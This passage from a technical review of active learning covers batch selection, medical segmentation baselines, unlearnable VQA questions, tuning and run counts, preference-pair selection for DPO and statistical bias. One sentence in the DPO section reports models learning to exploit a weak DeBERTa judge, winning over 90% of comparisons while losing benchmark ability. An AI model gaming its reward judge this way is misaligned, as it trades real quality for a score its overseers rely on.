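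Choosing 100 images from a pool of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds with PowerBALD, 82 seconds with BADGE and about 90 minutes with BatchBALD. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) introduces an approximation that makes joint scoring faster for large batches. But adding noise to individual scores did nearly as well as joint scoring when Kirsch and colleagues tested both on MNIST with repeated digits. On 500,000 traffic-camera images with many duplicates, PowerBALD matched BADGE, and both did slightly better than BALD, though each method was run only three times.

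Stale scores reduce accuracy most early on. Kirsch and colleagues froze the BALD scores of a model trained on 20 labels and kept using them to choose images. Accuracy kept up with normal active learning for only about 20 more labels. When they froze the scores at 120 labels, accuracy kept up for about 50 more. Repetition is therefore another reason active learning can lose with a small budget, and a team could reduce it by starting with small batches.

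### How much batch size matters

The effect also appears on ordinary datasets. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) tested selection rules on images, text and tables, with several batch sizes and 50 runs per setting. The differences below are between margin sampling and random sampling, in points of accuracy averaged over the learning curve. Splice and DNA contain gene sequences, USPS contains handwritten digits, and TopV2 contains requests to a voice assistant.

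| Dataset | Batch of 1 | Batch of 5 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| DNA | +3.2 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| USPS | +3.5 | +3.5 | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| TopV2 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +1.5 | not tested |

Margin sampling's advantage shrinks on all four datasets as batches grow. Repetition could cause this, but so could the less frequent score updates that come with larger batches. BADGE helps separate the two causes because it has the same number of updates but chooses more varied examples for each batch. Margin sampling beat BADGE on all four datasets with batches of one, by up to 3.5 points, but BADGE led on all four with batches of 50, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Those leads are small but consistent, so repetition probably accounts for some of margin sampling's lost advantage.

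Least-confidence sampling was even more sensitive to batch size. On DNA, with batches of one, it was the best rule apart from entropy and scored 3.5 points above random sampling. With batches of 100, it scored 7.4 points below random sampling. Two studies using different batch sizes could easily reach opposite conclusions about it.

### Medical scans and the choice of baseline

Repetition is a serious problem in 3D medical images, where neighbouring parts of a scan look much alike. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, compared five acquisition functions for segmentation, the task of marking which organ or tumour each point in a scan belongs to. Instead of labelling whole scans, the simulated annotators labelled small 3D blocks called patches. The team used four datasets with three budgets each and trained more than 7,500 models:

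- AMOS: 15 abdominal organs
- KiTS: kidneys and kidney tumours
- ACDC: three structures in the heart
- Hippocampus: the front and back parts of a small brain region

Plain random sampling is a weak baseline here because most of a scan is background, so Lüth and colleagues added a stronger one. It imitates an annotator looking through scans for things to label, without using a model's predictions. It draws a third of its patches at random and places the rest on or at the edge of a randomly chosen organ or other structure.

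Each of the five acquisition functions scored significantly better than plain random sampling in more than 37% of comparisons and lost in far fewer. Against the enriched sample, only entropy sampling won more often than it lost, and only slightly. Much of active learning's apparent benefit could therefore have come from labelling fewer patches of empty background, which can be done without measuring a model's uncertainty.

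The comparison with plain random sampling also overstates how much labeling work is saved. Every method gets the same number of patches, but a patch of pure background takes almost no time to label, while entropy sampling tends to pick patches full of structures that an annotator has to outline.

Active learning did better than the enriched sample on KiTS and Hippocampus, about as well on ACDC, and worse on AMOS. On AMOS, the acquisition functions kept choosing similar patches and undersampled some small organs. In some runs, the model failed to find the adrenal glands at all. Adding noise to the scores reduced these problems. Across the datasets, noise helped most with small budgets, while choosing the top-scoring patches without noise worked better later, as in the experiments on MNIST.

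The same team then designed a rule to fix these problems, ClaSP PE, which they describe in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*. It makes two changes to entropy sampling:

- For 66% of the patches, it multiplies the entropy by the predicted probability of each class in turn and takes an equal number of top-scoring patches for each class. This stratification keeps large organs from crowding out small ones.
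- It adds noise in the same way as PowerBALD, but raises $\beta$ from 1 to 100 over the course of labelling. Selection is fairly random at first and ends close to the ordinary top scorers.

ClaSP PE had the best average score across 24 settings, which covered the same datasets and budgets with two patch sizes. Its final Dice score averaged 72.8%, compared with about 67% for ordinary entropy sampling and 62% for plain random sampling. It was the only active rule whose average beat the enriched samples. It still lost to the strongest enriched sample in about 20% of comparisons, nearly all on AMOS with small budgets. AMOS has 15 organs, so an even split of 200 patches gives fewer than 14 per organ.

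Stratification improved the final scores. Adding constant noise then lowered them somewhat, but let the model learn more from each labelled piece of organ or tumour. Reducing the noise over time gave the best balance between the two.

Since the team had developed ClaSP PE on those four datasets, they also tried it on four new ones without changing its settings. These are the final Dice scores:

| Dataset | Plain random | Enriched random | Entropy | ClaSP PE |
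|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTS (liver and tumours) | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| WORD (16 organs) | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| ToothFairy2 (42 dental structures) | 64.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| MAMA MIA (breast tumours) | 58.2 | 45.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 |

ClaSP PE never did significantly worse than either random baseline on these datasets. Ordinary entropy sampling also did well, and finished slightly ahead on two of them. Surprisingly, the enriched sample, which had been the hardest baseline to beat, fell 13 points behind plain random sampling on MAMA MIA, probably because it contains too little healthy tissue. Lüth and colleagues had already seen this on KiTS, where models trained on enriched samples marked tumours and kidneys that weren't there.

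The hardest random baseline to beat varies by dataset. A new rule that beats plain random sampling on AMOS, or the enriched sample on MAMA MIA, has only beaten a weak baseline. A fair test needs both baselines, along with any other simple sampling plan that a sensible annotator could follow without a model.

### Questions that a model never learns to answer

Removing repetition doesn't help when the selected examples teach the model nothing. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in visual question answering, where a model picks the answer to a question about an image from a fixed list. They compared eight methods, including entropy sampling, BALD and three forms of core-set selection, using five models that ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large network pretrained on images and text.

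Two of the four datasets were large: VQA-2, with a pool of 400,000 questions written by people, and GQA, with 900,000 generated by a program. The other two, VQA-Sports and VQA-Food, had about 5,000 and 4,000 questions and only 20 possible answers each, to test whether the long answer lists in the large datasets were the problem.

No method reliably beat random sampling on any of the datasets. Least-confidence sampling had a slight advantage on VQA-Sports with one model, but with LXMERT on the same dataset every active method did worse than random sampling. Larger seed sets helped somewhat, but not enough to beat random sampling. In one test on VQA-2, the models started with half of the pool already labelled, and labelling the remaining 200,000 examples improved accuracy by only 2%, so no selection rule could have helped much there.

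To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues drew dataset maps, a tool that Swayamdipta and colleagues had introduced in 2020. A dataset map records how a model's predictions for each training example change during training. If $p_e$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after pass $e$ through the data, and there are $E$ passes, the map plots the mean and the standard deviation:

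$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_e - \mu)^2}$$

Confidence is the mean probability the model assigns to the correct answer across training epochs, and variability is the standard deviation. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 has high confidence and low variability, so it is easy to learn. One with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 has high variability, which means that the model's predictions change a lot between epochs. One with 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02 has low confidence and low variability, which means that the model has made no progress after training on the correct answer three times.

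In VQA-2 and the other question-answering datasets, 25–30% of the examples were of this last kind. Wrong labels were too rare to explain so many. Karamcheti and colleagues looked at random samples of 100 hard examples from VQA-2 and GQA, and every one belonged to a recognisable group:

- Reading text in the image, as in "What is the first word on the black car?"
- Outside knowledge, as in "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?"
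- Vague questions, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things
- Questions that take several steps, such as finding a box, then the road beside it, then the vehicle on that road

They call such groups collective outliers. Each question looks ordinary on its own, but together they form a separate task that the model can't do. For example, a model that can't read text in images won't learn to from a few thousand more questions about signs.

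### Why acquisition functions prefer them

Uncertainty sampling picks these questions because the model has low confidence in its answers. Labelling a few ordinary difficult examples makes the model more confident on similar ones, but it learns nothing from collective outliers, so its uncertainty about them stays high and the method keeps picking them. Core-set selection picks collective outliers because their features differ from those of the labelled examples. In the experiments, the active methods chose a large share of the least learnable questions in the early rounds and moved on to easier ones only when those ran low. Random sampling took each kind in proportion to its share of the pool.

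In theory BALD should avoid some of this trouble, because it ignores uncertainty that more data can't remove. When Kirsch and colleagues tested it on images of letters partly hidden behind other shapes, entropy sampling wasted labels on letters that nobody could identify, and BALD didn't. Adding noise also repaired most of the damage to entropy sampling. On questions beyond the model's ability, however, the passes through the network gave different wrong answers, and BALD counted their disagreement as uncertainty that a label could reduce.

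### Taking the outliers out

Karamcheti and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability from the pool, then running active learning again. When they removed 50% of the pool, active learning was up to two to three times as label-efficient as random sampling. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smallest at 10%.

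This is good evidence that the composition of the pool caused the failure, but the filter also removed examples that aren't outliers. If outliers make up 25–30% of the pool, they can be at most 60% of the removed half. Examples that the model always gets right also have low products, because they have almost no variability. Removing these easy examples probably isn't what made active learning look better, since it should mostly help random sampling, which would otherwise use labels on them.

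Batches in these experiments were also very large, at 10% of the pool (about 40,000 questions for VQA-2). Repetition within batches could explain some of the poor performance. But core-set selection is designed to avoid repetition and did no better, which suggests that repetition wasn't the main problem.

A practitioner can't use the filter, because drawing the map requires labelling the whole pool. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, drawing a new map from the labelled examples after each round and training a classifier to recognise which unlabelled examples are learnable.

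*Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) considered the same explanation for why active learning also did poorly at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the hard-to-learn examples from a pool that combined several datasets changed random sampling's accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each of four test sets. Such examples seem to do little harm to random sampling, at least with 4,000 labels.

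### Different rules fail on different shapes of data

Werner and colleagues built two small artificial datasets, each meant to make one family of rules fail. Honeypot has two easily separated clusters with a noisy region between them, where a classifier would put its boundary. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the benchmark, explains that points from both classes overlap in this region, so labels there are useless. This is an extreme form of the boundary noise that Uy studied.

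In Diverging Sine, the points of each class follow a wavy line. The two lines start at the same height on the left and move apart towards the right. A classifier needs many labels on the left, where the lines are close, and very few on the right. A rule that spreads its labels evenly wastes most of them on the right.

These are the average accuracies over 50 runs, with a budget of 60 labels chosen one at a time:

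| Rule | Honeypot | Diverging Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 72.1 | 93.3 |
| Margin | 70.4 | 94.1 |
| Entropy | 69.6 | 94.2 |
| BADGE | 69.0 | 94.1 |
| Core-set | 73.0 | 93.7 |
| TypiClust | 72.7 | 93.4 |

On Honeypot, uncertainty rules do worse than random sampling, core-set selection and TypiClust. On Diverging Sine, they do better than all three, though core-set selection and TypiClust still do at least as well as random sampling. BADGE does worst of these six methods on Honeypot, probably because it also favours uncertain points.

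The differences are modest and change with batch size. With batches of five, core-set selection only tied with random sampling on Honeypot, while BADGE moved ahead of it. The datasets show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how common either is in practice.

On the real datasets, no two types of data had the same top three rules. Margin sampling was best on text and tables, and least-confidence sampling was best on images. Some of these differences may come from batch size, because the rankings average over all the sizes tested, and least-confidence sampling did badly with large batches on DNA. The rankings are also unstable with few runs. Werner and colleagues twice drew three of their 50 runs at random, and TypiClust's average rank on Splice was 5.7 in one draw and 10.0 in the other.

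### Whether stronger models have fewer unlearnable examples

Which examples are collective outliers depends on the model. A network that can read text in images, as many current models can, could learn to answer questions about signs. It's unclear from the 2021 study whether this ability would make active learning effective. LXMERT, the strongest of the five models tested, gained no more from active learning than the others.

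Evidence from language models suggests that the set does shrink as models grow. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) sorted examples of preferred and rejected chatbot answers by how well models of different sizes predicted the preference. It counted 63.7% of the examples as easy for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71.2% for 7 billion and 81.3% for 14 billion. The difficult share fell by about half, from 36.3% to 18.7%. Examples that were difficult for the largest model were usually difficult for the smaller ones too, so there seems to be a shared core of examples that become easier only slowly as models grow.

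A larger model can't help when the necessary information is missing. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), language models with between 117 million and 14 billion parameters learned artificial languages made by disrupting the structure of ordinary text. Larger models learned most of these languages much better, except for those whose words were shuffled unpredictably, which destroyed part of the meaning. By the same reasoning, a stronger model should learn to answer questions that require reading, outside knowledge or several steps, but it still couldn't know which object someone had in mind when they asked what was on a full shelf.

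Neither study tested active learning. A direct test would repeat the 2021 experiment with a current model that handles images and text, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

Reducing the number of unlearnable examples might not reduce the share of labels wasted on them. Suppose a weak model is unsure about half of the pool, with unlearnable examples making up 30% of the pool and learnable ones 20%. If uncertainty sampling chose evenly among these uncertain examples, it would waste about 60% of its labels. If a stronger model cut those shares to 10% and 5%, uncertainty sampling would waste about two-thirds of its labels.

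## How training settings and pretrained models change the comparison

A model's accuracy depends on its training settings as well as on the examples it learns from. These settings include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the regularisation (techniques that discourage the model from memorising its training examples). When researchers compare a new active learning method with random-sampling scores from another study, they may therefore credit the method with a gain that came from different settings.

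Training settings can also distort the comparison within a single study. Researchers often tune their settings on the seed set and keep them for every later round. By the last round, the labelled set is several times larger, and an acquisition function may have filled it with difficult examples. The original settings may then suit random examples better than chosen ones, or the reverse, and the learning curves will make this look like an effect of selection.

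### Strong regularisation

In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning using Neural Networks* (2020), Munjal, Hayat and colleagues tried to remove these effects. They compared six acquisition methods with random sampling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using VGG16, a standard image network. Each run started with 10% of the training images labelled and added another 10% per round, up to 40%. In every round, they retuned the settings for every method, including random sampling, by training 50 networks and keeping the one that did best on held-out images.

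Each method had 25 runs, five on each of five seed sets. Across six methods and six combinations of dataset and budget, active learning had nine statistically clear wins over random sampling. The committee won in four of the six combinations, core-set selection and entropy sampling in two each, and BALD in one. On CIFAR-10, no method clearly beat random sampling until 40% of the images had labels. At that point, the committee averaged 85.1% accuracy and random sampling 83.1%. The committee's five networks only chose the images, and a separate network learned from them, so the gain didn't come from averaging several models' predictions.

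Munjal and colleagues then added two stronger kinds of regularisation. One applies a random series of transformations to each training image. The other saves the network's weights at several points during training and averages them. These are the accuracies with random sampling and 10% of the images labelled:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.2 | 34.7 |
| With weight averaging | 74.6 | 38.1 |
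| With random transformations | 76.4 | 38.0 |
| With both | 82.2 | 39.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the two techniques together added 13 points without any new labels. Random sampling with both techniques and 20% of the images labelled scored about 3 points higher than random sampling with standard training and 40% labelled, so the techniques cut the number of labels needed by more than half. With standard training, the committee needed more than 30% of the labels to match random sampling with 40%. If a study had used the two techniques only in its active learning runs, they would have accounted for most of its reported gain.

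Stronger regularisation also narrowed the gap between active learning and random sampling, and Munjal and colleagues concluded that active learning then had "marginal or no advantage". A likely reason is that the network trains on many transformed versions of each image, so it needs fewer new images to learn the same variation.

Active learning's lead narrows partly because a more accurate model has fewer errors left to remove. In one test, Munjal and colleagues trained another network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 images that VGG16 had chosen. With 40% of the images labelled, the best active method beat random sampling by 85.1% to 80.7% under standard training and by 93.3% to 91.8% under strong regularisation. The lead shrank from 4.4 points to 1.5, but active learning still removed 19% of random sampling's errors, compared with 23% under standard training. Each figure comes from one network,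 so the comparison is rough. On ImageNet, with 25% of the images labelled, core-set selection's lead fell only from 1.3 points to 0.9. The gain in points is marginal, but active learning could still remove a useful share of the remaining errors.

### How many runs a difference of one point needs

Two training runs with the same settings rarely give the same accuracy, because the network starts from different random weights and is trained on the images in a different order. These differences can build up in active learning, since a slightly different network selects different images, which then change the next network. Munjal and colleagues found a standard deviation in accuracy of 1 to 2 points, about the size of many published gains.

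Suppose that two methods really differ by $d$ points and that the standard deviation between runs is $s$. With $n$ independent runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a study needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

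runs of each method. For a difference of one point, that is about 16 runs if the standard deviation is 1 point and 63 if it is 2. With three runs each and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.4 points either side of the measured difference.

Strong regularisation reduces the number of runs needed by making results vary less. Halving the standard deviation cuts that number to a quarter. Researchers can also reduce it by giving both methods the same seed set and initial weights, then analysing the difference within each pair of runs. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, about eight to ten pairs are enough.

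The runs must also be independent, but Munjal and colleagues' runs weren't entirely independent. They tuned the settings on the first run for each seed set and reused them for the other four, so a lucky or unlucky search would affect all five runs in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove the error. One side experiment suggests that this can matter a lot. They varied the number of held-out images used to pick the best network, which shouldn't favour any acquisition function. The table shows each method's difference from random sampling, in points, on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the images labelled. Each score is an average of five runs.

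| Method | Held-out set of 2% | Held-out set of 5% | Held-out set of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-set | −3.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Entropy | −7.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| BALD | −0.9 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Committee | −2.7 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Least confidence | −2.9 | +0.3 | −5.3 |

With the smallest held-out set, all five methods lost to random sampling, and with the middle one, they all at least matched it. Random sampling scored 47.5%, 43.4% and 46.7%. The five runs behind each score had a standard deviation below 1 point, so these changes are too large to be ordinary variation between runs and probably come from the search for settings. To get trustworthy error bars, a study should repeat the tuning along with the training, although this multiplies the computation.

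### Seeds, graphics cards and batch size

In *Randomness is the Root of All Evil*, Ji, Kaestner and colleagues (2023) examined the sources of variation one at a time. They compared seven acquisition methods and random sampling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, starting from 1,000 labels and normally adding 2,000 per round. They tested every pair of methods at every budget and gave each method a penalty equal to the share of comparisons it significantly lost.

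Changing the seed set, the network's initial weights or the graphics card was enough to reorder the leading methods. On CIFAR-10, BADGE ranked third with a penalty of 0.08 on an Nvidia A100, but on an RTX 3090 its penalty was 0.26 and it fell behind BALD. Training can give different results on different cards even with identical random seeds. There is no obvious reason for one card to suit BALD and another BADGE, so changing the card probably acts like changing the random seed.

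The significance tests also produce some differences by chance. Ji and colleagues used three trials per comparison and a 90% confidence level, so two equally good methods would differ "significantly" in 10% of comparisons, with each losing about 5%. On the A100, least confidence had a penalty of 0.01, entropy 0.04, BADGE 0.08 and BALD 0.10, so their order means little. BADGE's penalty of 0.26 is well above the level expected by chance, but an unlucky start can make a method lose at many budgets, because later rounds keep the earlier labels.

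Core-set selection (0.53) and random sampling (0.67) had much higher penalties on the A100. Random sampling came last, doing worse than it had in Munjal and colleagues' experiments. Ji and colleagues used a different network, started with fewer labels and fixed the learning rate for all methods instead of retuning it. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

Larger batches seem to increase BALD's penalty, which rose from 0.03 with batches of 1,000 to 0.10 with 2,000 and 0.21 with 4,000. This fits the explanation that large batches contain more repetition and rely longer on outdated scores.

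The evidence is less clear on subsampling, which some studies use to save time by scoring only a random part of the pool in each round. On CIFAR-10, subsampling raised BALD's penalty from 0.03 to 0.11, but raised that of least confidence only from 0.03 to 0.04. On CIFAR-100, entropy and least-confidence sampling did better with subsampling. Subsampling might help by breaking up groups of similar images, or hurt by hiding useful ones, but three trials are too few to establish a pattern.

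### The 4.6 million combinations

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, tried to average out the noise by testing many combinations of settings. They used 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection rules, six batch sizes from 1 to 100, and three kinds of model (a small neural network, an SVM and a random forest). With five ways of splitting off the test data and 20 seed sets for each split, there were 4,636,800 combinations, which took about 3.6 million hours of processor time to run. The datasets had between 100 and 20,000 examples, so the results apply more to small classifiers than to large neural networks.

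They then drew random subsets of the combinations and checked how well each subset's ranking of the rules matched the full ranking. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the match varied so much that two studies of the same size could easily reach opposite conclusions. With 4,000 or more, the correlation with the full ranking was almost always above 0.8. A total of 4,000 combinations is roughly 140 runs for each of the 28 implementations.

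The choice of seed set and test split had little effect on the overall ranking. This is consistent with Ji and colleagues' finding that seeds reordered the leading methods. The advantage of a lucky seed set averages out over 92 datasets and 100 starting points per dataset, but it can decide the winner when a study has one dataset and three seeds. Batch size and model type still affected the rankings in the full experiment. When the researchers fixed either one, no subset's ranking reached a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. These effects are therefore real, and more runs with a single batch size or model wouldn't reveal them.

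The software also mattered. Scores for random sampling from two different packages had a correlation of 78.5%. Two correct versions of random sampling should differ only by chance, so this gives a rough idea of how much noise remains. Two versions of QUIRE, a more complicated rule, had a correlation of only 44.5%, which suggests that they differ by more than chance. Gonsior and colleagues found that different rules from the same package often had more similar results than the same rule from different packages. A paper that names its acquisition function but not its software may therefore omit a detail that affects its results.

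In the final ranking, only margin-based rules beat random sampling overall. On most datasets, the rules differed by less than 1%, so a change in rank often has little practical importance. The ranking also counts a missing result as zero, so rules that crashed or exceeded the five-minute limit per round rank lower than the quality of their chosen examples warrants.

### Why pretraining can push either way

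Pretraining can make a model's uncertainty useful sooner, as the results with SimCLR features on CIFAR-100 suggested. A network trained from scratch on 50 labels may be unsure about an image because it hasn't yet learned to recognise edges or textures, whereas a pretrained network is more likely to be unsure because the classes are hard to tell apart.

But pretraining also leaves less to learn. Suppose a network trained from scratch needs 5,000 labels to reach some target accuracy with random sampling, and 2,500 with active learning. With a pretrained network, the numbers might be 400 and 100. Data efficiency would double from 2 to 4, but active learning would save only 300 labels instead of 2,500. A study that compared the pretrained models after 2,500 labels might find no difference in accuracy, because both would already be near their maximum.

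Mussmann and Liang's formula also predicts that data efficiency would double if pretraining cut the limiting error from 10% to 5%, but it doesn't give the number of labels saved.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 also points both ways. In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) tested how better features affect active learning on ten text-classification tasks. They trained only a logistic regression on text representations from five large language models and two smaller ones, leaving the language models unchanged. This separates the quality of the representations from the difficulties of fine-tuning, which may have contributed to RoBERTa's unusual results in Ghose and Nguyen's study.

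Up to about 250 or 300 labels, TypiClust chose better seed sets than random sampling, and strong representations increased its advantage. On Banking77, a task with 77 types of customer questions, the advantage lasted beyond 500 labels with the strongest representations. On QNLI, a task with two classes, TypiClust and random sampling were almost equal even at 50 labels. Core-set selection was usually worse than random sampling.

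After the seed set, BADGE and the uncertainty rules did well on many tasks, and better representations often helped them. Margin sampling did especially well on some datasets, but no rule was best everywhere. A model's place on a public ranking of text representations didn't reliably predict which rule would work with it. Ghose and Nguyen had similarly seen a lower-ranked representation give larger gains from active learning.

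The budgets may have hidden some of the effect. Rauch and colleagues set each budget at the point where random sampling with representations from BERT, an older and weaker model, stopped improving. The stronger models probably levelled off earlier, which would have left little room for the selection rules to differ in later rounds.

Experiments on images provide some further support for active learning with pretrained models. *To Label or Not to Label* (2025) reports efficient early learning on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR features, using both TypiClust and margin sampling. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) tested rules that mix confident, uncertain and random choices, and reports consistent improvements both when training from scratch and with DINOv2. The same paper introduced those rules, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

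In chemistry, pretraining sometimes removes the need for active learning. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of models that predict atomic energies and forces, describes cases in which a pretrained model works on new combinations of elements without extra labels. But it reports that only 2.8–5% of models met an accuracy target of 0.1 electronvolts for the energy needed to form a crystal defect. Extra labels may still be necessary for properties like this, though the low pass rate doesn't show that active learning would choose them better than random sampling.

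### Choosing preference pairs for language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which response a person or another model preferred. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an implicit reward

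$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

In online DPO, the model keeps generating new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them, so active learning has a constant supply of pairs to choose from. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) and Kveton and colleagues (2025) had already combined active learning with preference training to get more from each label.

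Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared one active selection rule with random pairs. The rule has two steps:

1. Generate $M$ responses to each prompt and keep the prompts with the highest estimated entropy, $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log \pi_\theta(y^{(m)} \mid x)$.
2. Among those prompts, choose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, $|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|$.

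The entropy step picks prompts that the model could answer in many ways. As written, the formula doesn't adjust for length, so it also favours prompts with long answers, just as least confidence favours long sentences.

Unlike ordinary uncertainty sampling, the reward step picks the pairs whose order the model already predicts most confidently. The model learns little from such a pair if the judge agrees with its prediction. At a reward difference of 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference is only about a tenth of its size at zero if the judge agrees, and nearly twice its size at zero if the judge disagrees. The value of the rule therefore depends on how often the model's confident predictions are wrong.

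Oh and colleagues ran their experiments on four models with up to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples for each. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and easily exploited model, through the reward models Skywork and Beaver, to three versions of GPT-5. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the reference model's, and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

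Active selection did not consistently improve win rates over random selection. For Qwen3-1.7B, both methods won about 50–60% of comparisons when Skywork was the judge, but active selection did worse than random selection when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Random selection was also competitive for Qwen2.5-7B with the GPT-5 judges. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need only a little steering, and that their own responses already provide enough useful pairs.

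A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. With DeBERTa as the judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons but lost over 10 points on the benchmarks. They had learned to write responses that DeBERTa scored highly, which weakened their general ability.

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took 20.2 times as long with active selection as with random sampling. The experiments used automated judges, which label pairs quickly. If expert annotators needed several minutes for each pair, the extra computing time would matter less, but active selection would still have to choose pairs whose labels were more useful than those of randomly chosen pairs.

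Gemma-2B was an exception. In harmlessness training, it sometimes lost much of its general ability with random pairs, but not with actively chosen ones. These are the average changes on the benchmarks, in points, with standard deviations:

| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

The standard deviations with random pairs are large because some runs collapsed and others didn't. Rare collapses are hard to compare in a small experiment. If each run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, three runs would all avoid it about 30% of the time. But active selection avoided collapse with both judges, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

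The reward step might explain the stability. If the judge usually agrees with the model's confident predictions, the chosen pairs cause small updates, and the model stays closer to the reference. This would also fit the harmlessness results with GPT-5-mini as the judge, where active selection preserved benchmark accuracy better for every model but random selection had higher win rates. Oh and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A lower learning rate or stopping training earlier might give similar protection without the twentyfold delay.

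The study tested only one selection rule, so its results don't rule out gains from choosing pairs the model is unsure about or pairs that cover a range of topics. The results also may not apply to much larger models. Stronger pretraining could leave even less to gain from selection, but large models could also respond differently to preference training.

Active selection has done better with another kind of feedback. *SynAct* (2026) trains language-model agents on multi-step tasks with help from an expert. Selection based on the outcomes of the agents' attempts beat random, entropy-based and success-based selection in a comparison covering eight settings from a database-query benchmark and a crafting game. All four rules chose from the same attempts and used the same expert, so differences in the available data can't explain the result. But each rule had only one full training run per setting,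 so the size of any single gain is uncertain. The feedback was also on attempts at a task, and success at a task is easier to check than which of two chatbot answers someone would prefer.

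## What non-random selection does to the training objective

Training minimizes a model's average loss on the labelled examples, where loss is a penalty that grows as a prediction gets worse. The real aim is a low average loss over all the cases the model will be used on. The labelled examples are a good substitute for those cases only if they are typical of them. Active learning picks unusual examples, so the model trains on a different mix of cases from the one it will be used on.

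Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, showed how to remove the bias that non-random selection introduces into the training objective. Removing it improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse.

### Three versions of the average loss

Write $L_n$ for a model's loss on example $n$. The pool has $N$ examples, annotators label $M$ of them, and $i_m$ is the example they label at step $m$. There are three averages to keep apart:

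- Population risk, $r = \mathbb{E}[L]$, is the average over everything the model could meet.
- Pool risk, $\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n$, is the average over the pool.
- Sample risk, $\tilde{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_{i_m}$, is the average over the labelled examples.

Training minimises the sample risk because the population risk can't be calculated and calculating the pool risk would require labelling every example in the pool. If the pool is a random sample of the population and the labelled examples are a random sample of the pool, all three risks are equal on average for a fixed model. With active selection, the labelled examples are no longer a random sample of the pool, and the resulting average difference between the sample risk and the pool risk is the statistical bias. The sample risk is usually too high, because the examples a model is unsure about are harder than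 average.

Selection changes which inputs get labels, but not the right label for any input. A model flexible enough to represent the true relationship could therefore learn it from a random or a selected sample, given enough labels. In 1992, David MacKay dismissed the bias on the Bayesian argument that the labels contain all the evidence, regardless of how the examples were chosen. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this assumes the model has the right form. For example, a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so its best position depends on where the examples lie.

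Few researchers correct for the bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that cite Gal and colleagues' 2017 work on images. Two mentioned the bias, and none did anything about it.

### Weighting each label

The remedy is to give each labelled example a weight, which is low if the selection rule was likely to choose it and high if it was unlikely to. Suppose a pool of ten has nine easy examples with a loss of 0.1 each and one hard example with a loss of 2.0. The true mean is 0.29. A rule draws one example, with probability 0.05 for each easy one and 0.55 for the hard one. The expected loss of the example it draws is

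$$9 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times 2.0 = 1.145$$

which is almost four times the true mean. Random sampling would give every example a probability of 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by the actual probability gives a weight of 2 for an easy example and about 0.18 for the hard one, and the expected value becomes
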